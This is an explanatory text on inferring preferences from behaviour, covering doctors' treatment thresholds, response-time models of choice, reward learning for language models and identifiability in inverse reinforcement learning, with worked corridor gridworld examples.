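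Economists often present the gambles as a price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between the same sure outcome and a gamble slightly better than the one in the row above. If the chance of tea starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points per row to 100%, our agent would choose coffee in the first three rows and the gamble in the rest. This places the utility of coffee between 0.3 and 0.4. The list also helps researchers spot some mistakes, because someone who switches back and forth cannot have a single threshold.

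### Ten well-chosen questions

An observer who can choose each question in the light of earlier answers can find a threshold much faster. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time. Suppose the doctor's threshold is 0.3 and the observer asks about hypothetical patients:

| Question | Patient's chance of a heart attack | Doctor's answer | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Treat | 0 to 0.5 |
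| 2 | 25% | Don't treat | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 37.5% | Treat | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 31.25% | Treat | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 28.125% | Don't treat | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 10 | 29.98% | Don't treat | 0.2998 to 0.3008 |

After ten answers, the range has width 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024. If the observer initially thought every value of c equally likely, each answer provided one bit of information. Each further question halves the range again, whereas choices between certain outcomes stop being informative once the observer knows how the agent ranks those outcomes.

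An observer who has to wait for patients learns far more slowly than one who chooses the questions. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly, ten patients leave a range about 1/6 wide on average, and narrowing that average to 1/1024 takes about 2,000 patients. The number of questions needed to reach a width of ε grows with the logarithm of 1/ε if the observer chooses them, and with 1/ε if the observer waits.

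Choosing the questions has drawbacks too. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may respond differently to risks described to them than to risks they have experienced. The most informative questions are also probably the hardest to answer, because they lie closest to the threshold. Halving also requires every answer to be right, because the search never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the doctor answers 1% of questions wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is almost 10%.

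In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) showed 200 clinicians written cases and randomly varied the probability of disease. This let them collect decisions across a broad range of probabilities without adapting the questions. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the treatment threshold was 76% for American physicians and 58% for Swiss ones.

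An observer has to know what a doctor's options were before using a threshold to infer how bad the doctor considers each error. The American physicians could order tests, so their 76% treatment threshold marks the point where they would rather treat at once than test first. Putting 76% into the formula for c would wrongly suggest that they consider needless treatment three times as bad as a missed heart attack. The point where physicians stopped ruling out the disease was far lower, at 3.8% for the Americans and 0.7% for the Swiss.

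### What the doctor believes

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows each patient's true probability of a heart attack and that the doctor's beliefs match it. Suppose two doctors both start treating at a true probability of 10%. One judges risks accurately and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. The other thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, so this doctor starts treating at a believed risk of 20% and considers a missed heart attack only four times as bad. Both treat the same patients, so an observer who sees only their decisions cannot tell which doctor is which.

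This matters for one use that Laidlaw and Russell suggest, checking whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. Different thresholds might mean that the doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups, or misjudges the risk in one of them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* describes the same problem in studies of discrimination, where many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same unequal treatment.

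In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) examines how far observers can separate preferences from beliefs, using judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs if every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's utility, or if nothing limits how detained defendants might have behaved if released. Rambachan therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as past misconduct before trial, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random, so comparing judges also limits how detained defendants might have behaved.

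Under these assumptions, at least 20% of the city's judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court. The test shows that those judges had inaccurate beliefs, a utility function that did not take this simple form, or both. It cannot prove that their beliefs were wrong, because a judge with accurate beliefs would also fail it if the defendant's past misconduct directly affected the judge's utility.

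A researcher can at least ask a language model for its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one prompt and for a decision in another, then estimated the cost ratio that best explained the decisions. Many models were fairly consistent but poor at describing the costs their decisions implied.

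However, a model may base its decision on a different probability from the one it states when asked separately. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same evidence with and without stated penalties for each mistake. The models' stated probabilities shifted when the penalties were included, and their actions often contradicted even the new probabilities. Fine-tuning the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action with the lowest expected penalty made them much more coherent, including in subject areas absent from the training data. For models without such training, a threshold calculated from separately stated probabilities could be badly wrong.

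### Expected utility

The formula for c also assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, about patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. The blood-clot cases kept the probability of disease at 50% and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms, as a threshold rule predicts. But a model that combined calculation with anticipated regret matched individual decisions better than expected utility did.

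This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it seems. The expected-utility threshold was based on benefits and harms from the medical literature, while the regret measure came from the physicians themselves. A physician who maximised expected utility but valued the outcomes differently from the literature would have counted against the theory. Inverse decision theory allows for such physicians because it is used to infer their values.

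Other departures from expected utility would distort the measurements. If someone treats a 10% chance as though it were 20%, and switches at 10% in a standard gamble, their measured utility is 0.1 when it should be 0.2. A utility function fitted to small gambles may also be a poor guide to large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin considered a risk-averse person who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If that person maximises expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

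### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell's method can also work when the doctor ignores some of the evidence. Suppose a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them. If the observer knows this, they can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone, and look for the switch on that scale. The formula for the number of patients stays the same, but p_c now measures how common borderline patients are on the new scale. The proof requires that raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat, which is true in this example.

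If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the number of patients that guarantees success grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c.

Here d is at least the VC dimension of the set of rules the doctor might be using, which is the largest number of patients for whom those rules could produce every possible pattern of decisions. If the doctor uses s of n available measurements, d grows only about as fast as s × log n, so irrelevant entries on a patient's chart add little to the number of patients needed. The 1/ε² term has a larger effect, since halving a small error can now take four times as many patients. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case in which no method can avoid this.

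The remaining symbol, α, limits how suddenly two sets of rules can diverge as c changes. Without such a limit, the observer may never learn c. In Laidlaw and Russell's counterexample, two measurements are always either both positive or both negative. One doctor looks only at the first measurement and has a threshold of 2/5, while another looks only at the second and has a threshold of 3/5. Each doctor's best rule is to treat when the measurement is positive, so they treat the same patients. Yet the first doctor considers a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as needless treatment, and the second considers it only two-thirds as bad.

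An observer who knows only that a doctor is close to optimal may also be unable to infer the doctor's preferences. For any permitted amount of extra expected loss, however small, Laidlaw and Russell construct a population of patients in which the same decisions are acceptable for two quite different values of c. Few of these patients have probabilities between the two values, so deciding those cases wrongly adds little to the average loss. The hurried doctor may make many more mistakes, but an observer can work out that doctor's preferences because the observer knows what the doctor is ignoring.

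## Shoppers who almost always skip: response times

An online retailer shows a shopper one product after another, and the shopper buys or skips each one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example because most shoppers skip nearly everything. If a shopper has skipped a pair of socks and a lamp every time they appeared, the retailer cannot tell from those choices which one the shopper dislikes more, but it can also record how long each decision took. A quick skip suggests a strong dislike, and a slow one suggests that the shopper was tempted.

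Psychologists have found this pattern in many kinds of decision. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments in which people took longer to choose between colours they liked about equally, and to say which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were close.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model turns this pattern into formulas. It treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence:

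1. The person spends some time taking in the options. This is the non-decision time.
2. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred option at a rate of Δ per second. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way, with a variance that grows by 1 each second.
3. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, or the second if it reaches −a. The time this takes is the decision time.

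A cautious person has a high barrier, and so decides more slowly and more consistently. Let Δ be the utility of the first option minus that of the second, and count a choice of the first as +1 and of the second as −1. Then

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ)),

E[choice] = tanh(aΔ),

E[time] = (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ), or a² if Δ = 0.

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is very close to 1 when aΔ is large. The first formula is the Boltzmann-rational one with β = 2a, so choices alone still reveal only the product of a and Δ. Dividing the second formula by the third gives a different combination:

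Δ/a = E[choice] / E[time].

This identity holds because there are two ways to calculate the average evidence at the moment of decision. The evidence at that moment is either a or −a, so its average is a × E[choice]. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence is also the drift rate multiplied by the average time, Δ × E[time].

If we count skipping as the first option, E[choice] is 1 for a shopper who always skips, so Δ/a is 1 divided by the average decision time. Decision times therefore give cardinal information about the shopper's preferences even though the choices never vary. If the shopper takes 0.25 seconds on average to reject the lamp and 0.5 seconds to reject the socks, the utility gap for the lamp is twice as large.

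The spread of the decision times can separate Δ from a. When choices are nearly deterministic, the times have a mean of about a/Δ and a variance of about a/Δ³, so the mean divided by the variance is about Δ². The unit of utility is still a convention, because the model sets the variance of the noise to 1 per second.

### How much the times add

Li and colleagues compare an estimator that uses only choices with one that divides the average choice by the average decision time. If a is known, the variance of the estimated gap for a single pair is about 1/(n × w), where n is the number of choices and w is a weight. For the choice-only estimator, w is a² times the variance of the choice, which is the Fisher information in different units. For the other estimator, w is the expected decision time. With a barrier of 1, the weights are:

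| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the favourite | Choice-only weight | Expected decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Since β is 2 here, these gaps are 2, 4 and 8 logits. To measure a gap of 8 logits with a standard error of 0.5, an observer needs about 11,900 choices if they see only the choices, but 64 choices if they also know the decision times.

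Those 64 decisions take only 16 seconds in total, excluding non-decision time. In this model, the precision of the estimate depends only on the total decision time observed, so many quick decisions are as informative as a few slow ones that take the same total time.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem for learning from many pairs at once, when utility is a weighted sum of a product's features. In the theorem, every pair has the same weight, which is the smallest expected decision time across all the queries. If one pair has a gap of 1 and another a gap of 4, both get a weight of 0.25, which is below the choice-only weight of 0.42 for the first pair. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the variance, so the lower weight does not mean that using times would make the estimate worse. The theorem does not establish which estimator is better when preferences are weak.

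Li and colleagues simulated learners that each asked 50 questions about ten made-up options and then had to identify the best one. As the researchers made the preferences stronger, the estimator that used only choices at first made fewer mistakes, because the best option stood out more, and then made more, because the answers became too predictable. Adding decision times helped most with strong preferences and made little difference with weak ones.

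### Simulations based on real people

Li and colleagues then used three existing datasets of people's choices and response times:

| Task | People | Questions per person | Average barrier | Average non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles, each with an even chance of two foods | 42 | 60 to 200 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Saying yes or no to a snack, compared with a fixed reference snack | 31 | about 170 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
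| Choosing between two snacks | 39 | 49 to 100 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

Li and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to each person and used it to simulate that person's answers. A program then had limited time to find the person's favourite option. It asked questions in phases and dropped the least promising options after each phase. The researchers ran this simulation 300 times per person for each method and time limit.

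In all three datasets, the program made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices. A choice-only program that concentrated on close pairs did worse than both versions. Close pairs are informative when every comparison takes the same time, but here they used up more of the time limit, and the program had to guess which pairs were close.

These results depend on the diffusion model being right, because every simulated answer was generated by the same model that the estimator assumes. Real data were used only to set each simulated person's preferences, barrier and non-decision time.

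### Inferring preferences without assuming a noise distribution

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, without assuming a particular distribution of noise, an observer can learn nothing about a person's preferences from choices alone, not even which option the person prefers on average. In their example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. The person takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has a higher average utility because the person sometimes likes it much more than the certain payment. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the certain payment has the higher average utility.

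Response times can help if people decide faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster. Let p be the probability that a person chooses x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made within time t. The data reveal that x has at least as high an average utility as y if, for every t,

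p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t).

For any deadline, however early, the person must be at least as likely to have chosen x by then as to have chosen y.

To see why, let v be the felt difference that leads to a decision in exactly time t. The person chooses x within that time if the difference in favour of x is larger than v, and likewise for y. The condition therefore means that, for every v, differences larger than v favour x at least as often as they favour y, so the average difference can't favour y.

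In the gamble example, the condition fails in both directions. The person chooses the certain payment more often overall, but the largest felt differences all favour the gamble, so the fastest choices are all gambles. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than reaching the wrong answer by assuming symmetry. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the condition always identifies the preferred option if the data come from a model with symmetric noise or from a standard diffusion model.

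For a near-deterministic agent, this test mostly confirms an order that was already fairly clear. A second theorem assumes symmetric noise and compares the sizes of gaps. Suppose a person usually chooses z over both x and y. For each pair, if the person chooses z with probability p, the observer finds the response time that separates the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of those choices from the rest. The pair with the longer time has the smaller gap, Δ, because under symmetric noise felt differences above 2Δ are as common as slips, so that time corresponds to a felt difference of 2Δ.

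But if the person chooses z 99.97% of the time, the relevant percentile is the fastest 1 in 3,000 choices. To estimate it, an observer would need thousands of choices and a good estimate of how often the person slips. The diffusion model requires far fewer choices because it uses the average of all the response times, but it assumes a specific relationship between response times and gaps.

### When people answer each question only once

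Averaging the times for one pair requires repeated answers, but datasets for training reward models usually contain many different pairs, with few answers to each. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) instead train one model to predict the average decision time for any pair and another to predict the utility gap. Errors in the predicted times could distort the predicted gaps.

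They reduce this problem by choosing a loss function in which small errors nearly cancel. Let Y be the choice (+1 or −1), T the observed decision time, t the predicted average time, r the gap to be learned and r₀ a rough estimate of the gap, which can come from choices alone. With a barrier of 1, training minimises the average of

(Y − r₀ × (T − t) − r × t)².

If t is too high by a small amount e, then r × t is too high by r × e, while r₀ × (T − t) is too low by r₀ × e. When r₀ is close to r, these two errors almost cancel.

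For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own estimate grows only polynomially. Their result also improves on Li and colleagues' theorem because it averages over all the questions instead of giving every question the weight of the fastest one.

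Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear rewards, on rewards from random neural networks, and on about 500,000 examples from a dataset of computer-generated images. For the images, an existing scoring model stood in for people. The new loss function gave the most accurate rewards in all three settings. However, the researchers generated all the response times with the diffusion model, even for the images, so the experiments don't show whether real response times would help as much.

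*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about the times. Its method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster ones. It uses only the order of the times and never compares one person's times with another's. In simulations where people worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. A method that assumed an exact formula linking times to gaps, but ignored the differences in speed between people, did worse than Bradley-Terry.

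Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' answers. The times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which added to the recorded times.

ResponseRank did work on MultiPref when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, scoring 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. But agreement measures how consistently people choose, so it can't rank comparisons on which everyone agrees. Response times could in principle rank them, which makes their failure on real data more disappointing.

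### What else affects response times

Non-decision time matters most when decisions are quick. Suppose a shopper with a barrier of 1 takes 0.75 seconds to look at each product, which is about the average non-decision time in the food-gamble data. With gaps of 4 and 2, the total response times average about 1.00 and 1.23 seconds. An observer who mistook these for decision times would conclude that the first gap was 1.3 times the second, when it is actually twice as large.

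Li and colleagues found that using total response times made almost no difference to their program's success, but the program only had to find the best option, which is easier than measuring the gaps. Subtracting a constant would fix the example above, but Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. For example, a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the reader likes it.

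A lapse of attention can also look like a weak preference. If a shopper makes 63 decisions in 0.25 seconds each and one in 30 seconds because the phone rang, the average time rises to 0.71 seconds and the estimated gap falls from 4 to 1.4. Li and colleagues removed extreme times from one of the snack datasets before fitting their model. They also suggest using eye tracking to identify unreliable responses. Ranking the times, as ResponseRank does, limits the effect of a single extreme value, but it does not help if someone is distracted throughout.

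Comparing people is harder still. The fitted barriers in the food-gamble data ranged from 0.72 to 2.47, so two people with the same Δ/a could have values of Δ that differ by a factor of more than three. Even estimating each person's barrier would not show whose preference was stronger, because the model measures each person's utility in units of that person's own noise.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same barrier but different preferences. Suppose the barrier is 1, and 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 while 30% prefer B to A by 4. People choose A about 62% of the time, but B has the higher average utility. Choices alone can't reveal this, but the people who choose B tend to decide much faster. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together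 can recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only one question.

Echenique and colleagues tested this on 98 people's real choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They tried to recover the group's average weights on money and delay from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the relative weights, the method that used response times scored about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. This is evidence that real response times can help, although the choice-only method was already very accurate. They also excluded two people who had always made the same kind of choice, whose preference strength is the hardest to infer without response times.

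*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) had earlier fitted a diffusion model to data from the same experiment and predicted people's choices with an average error rate of 6%. That supports the model as a description of behaviour, but a model can predict choices well and still get the sizes of the gaps wrong.

### The length of a language model's reasoning

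Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether its length resembles human response time. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. For individual decisions, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Reasoning length is therefore a poor measure of how close a single decision was, but its average over many similar decisions may be a good one.

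Question length can confuse such comparisons, just as reading time does for people. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took more time on longer items (a correlation of 0.67), so the researchers adjusted for item length before comparing people with models. Greater difficulty may not always lengthen reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that two models wrote more as easy questions became harder for them, but not consistently so on hard questions.

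These experiments measured how difficult a task was for models, not how strongly the models preferred one outcome to another. Reasoning length might help rank a model's preferences by strength, but it needs to be checked against gaps measured another way, such as with lotteries or logits, before it is used in the diffusion formulas.

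## An optimal agent in a sequential task

The shopper's decision to skip a lamp had no effect on which product came next. In many tasks, though, an action changes the choices the agent will face later. Each choice then depends on both what the agent gets immediately and what it expects to get later, and an observer who wants to infer its preferences has to separate the two.

IRL researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for every move, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t moves away is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent with a low γ is impatient. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

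In a gridworld, the states are squares that the agent moves between. A small example is a corridor with coffee at the left end, tea at the right end and three squares in between, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. On each turn the agent moves one square left or right, and the task ends when it reaches a drink. Tea gives a reward of 10, coffee gives 5, and other moves give nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent in square 1 can get coffee on its first move, worth 5, or tea on its third, worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so it should move right.

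The optimal value function Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], where V(s) = max_a Q(s, a).

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. V(s) is the value of state s, which is zero once the task has ended. The utility gap Δ between two actions is now the difference between their Q values:

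| Square | Q for left | Q for right | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 |

### Rewards that fit the same route

An observer who watches this agent in every square sees it walk right each time. Many other rewards would produce the same policy:

| Tea | Coffee | Any other move | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Either drink, but preferably tea |
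| 10 | 8 | 0 | Tea only slightly more than coffee |
| 10 | −1,000 | 0 | Tea, and above all no coffee |
| −1 | −11 | −1 | To stop walking without having coffee |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent in the fourth row has no interest in tea, but it stops at the tea because it dislikes walking and that is the nearest stopping place without coffee.

If only the drinks carry a reward and tea is worth 10, walking right everywhere is optimal as long as coffee is worth no more than 8.1. So the observer gets a little cardinal information, because the agent is willing to wait for tea. An observer who only saw the agent start from square 2 would never see it choose in square 1, and could conclude only that coffee is worth no more than 10.

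The zero reward in the last row is a well-known example from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper. If nothing has any value, every policy is optimal, including this one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition that, in every state, the observed action must be at least as good as each alternative, assuming the agent follows the observed policy afterwards. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because 0 ≥ 0. A constant utility function caused the same problem for revealed preference.

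Watching the agent in more environments cannot rule out the zero reward either. An indifferent agent might behave exactly like one that wants tea, so no method can be sure of recognising indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only when the agent cares about something.

### Knowing every optimal action

The zero reward fits the agent's behaviour because the observer can't tell whether the agent avoids walking left or merely happens not to do it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse than the ones it does take. That rules out the zero reward, under which every action is optimal and the agent would sometimes walk left.

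They prove that this agent's policy reveals which actions are optimal in each state and nothing more. Another reward R′ fits the behaviour if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every action,

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions the agent takes. These numbers turn out to be the values of the states under R′. As in Afriat's theorem, the test is whether suitable numbers exist, and a great many rewards usually pass. The first four rewards in the table all do.

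Ties are more informative. If the agent sometimes went left from square 1 and sometimes right, coffee would be worth exactly 81% as much as tea, provided that only the drinks carry a reward. We would learn nothing more from how often it went each way, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the rewards affect the policy only by determining which actions are optimal. Without that assumption, an agent could in principle encode its whole reward function in the decimal places of a single probability.

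### Exact choice probabilities

Now suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational, with Q(s, a) as the value of each action. With β = 1, it walks right 95.7% of the time from square 1, 84.7% from square 2 and 87.0% from square 3. An observer who knows β and these exact probabilities can calculate all three gaps. (With β = 10, the agent would walk left from square 1 about once in 29 trillion visits, so no realistic sample would provide the exact probabilities.)

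Even the gaps between action values do not determine the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing a Boltzmann policy and its β exactly determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states.

Potential shaping goes back to work by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell in 1999. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which must be zero for states that end the task. Then change every reward to

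R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose square 2 has a potential of 10 and the other squares have none. The agent then earns an extra 9 whenever it enters square 2 and loses an extra 10 whenever it leaves. For an agent in square 1, these changes cancel out if it goes to square 2, because the loss from leaving comes one move later and is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that starts in square 2 loses 10 whichever way it goes. All the gaps stay the same, so the observer can't tell whether the agent cares only about drinks or also enjoys entering the middle square and hates leaving it.

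Redistribution requires chance. Suppose the floor beside the tea is slippery, so that walking right from square 3 reaches the tea with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If tea is worth 10 and slipping is worth nothing, the attempt has an expected reward of 8. The expected reward is also 8 if tea is worth 5 and slipping is worth 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. Because Q depends only on the expected reward, the agent that values slipping more than tea would behave just like the one that is indifferent to slipping. Rewards for impossible moves, such as jumping from square 1 to the tea, can take any value.

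Many researchers assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. This assumption rules out redistribution but usually still allows potential shaping.

### Why the values stay unknown

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the remaining ambiguity in terms of the value function. Their agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which is 1/β times the entropy of its choices. Its choices follow the Boltzmann formula, using Q values that allow for its own future randomness. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and pick any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward produces both:

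R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. So the policy places no restriction on how valuable the agent finds each state.

This is because the corridor has six rewards, one for each direction in each square, but only three independent probabilities, since the chances of going left and right in each square must add up to 1. The three remaining unknowns are the values of the three squares.

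If the observer sets every v(s) to zero and β is 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. In square 1, the reward is −0.04 for walking right and −3.14 for walking left. An agent with these rewards dislikes walking left, but has no interest in either drink and no reason to think ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent like this one.

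### Two discount rates

Observing a more impatient agent would help distinguish these explanations. If γ falls to 0.5, tea is worth only 2.5 from square 1, so an agent that wants the drinks will usually take the coffee, while an agent that dislikes walking left will still usually go right. An observer can rarely set an agent's patience directly, but a known chance that the task will end after each move has the same effect as lowering γ.

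Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can fix the reward up to a constant. The reward must be the same in both cases and depend only on the state and action, and the observer must know β. The discount rates or the transition probabilities must also differ enough that no change in the rewards could go unnoticed in both cases, apart from adding a constant. Such a hidden change would have to satisfy

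w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where w and w̃ are the changes in value it causes in the two cases, and γ̃ and Ẽ refer to the second case. There is one equation for each combination of state and action, and only two unknowns per state, so hidden changes are unlikely if the actions have varied effects.

The corridor is an exception. The agent behaves the same at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 if we add 1 to the reward for each drink, add 1.45 to the reward for each move into square 2, and subtract 1.4 from the reward for each move out of it. An agent in square 1 gains 1 from these changes if it takes the coffee. If it walks to the tea instead, it gains 1.45 − 1.4γ + γ², which also equals 1 at both discount rates. Every other route from square 1 or 3 gains 1 too, and all routes from square 2 lose the same amount at a given discount rate. The changes don't affect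 behaviour because the agent always alternates between square 2 and its neighbours. If it could also stand still, the two policies would determine the reward.

They would even determine the constant, because the corridor task ends. If every move earned an extra 5, the agent would earn more by pacing up and down than by finishing. The tasks in this theorem by Cao and colleagues never end, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's choices.

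They also tested the idea on a random task with ten states and five actions. Given only the exact policy for γ = 0.95, searches from six starting points found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true ones. When the policy for γ = 0.25 was added, all six searches came close to the true reward, up to a constant, and the errors were about a tenth as large. If the policies are instead estimated from data and the two values of γ are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

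One policy can be enough to identify the reward if the reward depends only on the state. Suppose each move has only one possible outcome, and link any two squares that the agent can reach in one move from the same square. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy determines such a reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of links connect all the squares. A corridor in which the agent must always move doesn't meet this condition, because the links join only alternate squares.

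### Questioning an agent that never slips

The last few results rely on noisy choices. If an agent always acts optimally, the observer can instead change the environment until the agent's behaviour switches. For example, with γ = 0.9, the observer can keep the coffee one move away from the agent and lengthen the corridor on the tea's side. When the tea is seven moves away, it is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.3, and the agent still walks to it. When it is eight moves away, it is worth 4.8, and the agent takes the coffee. If only the drinks carry a reward, coffee must be worth between 48% and 53% as much as tea.

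Amin and Singh give a similar example in a larger gridworld. An agent takes the shortest route to a square x, and the observer can't tell whether it also values a square y that lies on some of the routes. After the observer moves the walls, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. This shows that the agent places some value on y and gives a rough idea of how that value compares with x's.

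No environment can reveal the unit or the zero point of an optimal agent's reward, at least in tasks that never end. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can build any environment from the same states can find out everything else:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, which of the two to stay in. One environment can test every pair at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000 states in ten rounds. Another tournament finds the worst.
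2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds separately for each state, halving the range of possible rewards every time.

The second step applies the standard gamble to every state at once. With 1,000 states, about 30 environments are enough to measure every reward to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and with the precision.

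Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also recover the unit, by adding rewards of known size. In each state, the agent can stay or leave for a reference state, and the observer varies a known bonus for staying until the agent switches between staying and leaving. The bonus at which it switches measures how much the agent dislikes the state compared with the reference. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.001, however many states there are.

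Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh consider one who must choose from a limited list of environments. Their method always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more environments to do almost as well as the best possible strategy.

They tested the method on a simulated agent in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For comparison, they tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the reward from the agent's complete policy in a single maze. Even with the best of these, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5. They report that using their method to choose a series of mazes was effective.

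### Reusing a learned reward

People often infer a reward to train another agent. If that agent will work in the same environment, most of the ambiguity is harmless. Any reward with the right optimal actions will train a robot to walk to the tea, even one that penalizes walking left instead of rewarding tea. The zero reward is an exception. It fits any policy the observer sees because it makes every action optimal, so a robot trained with it could do anything. The observer can rule it out if they know that the actions the agent never takes are worse.

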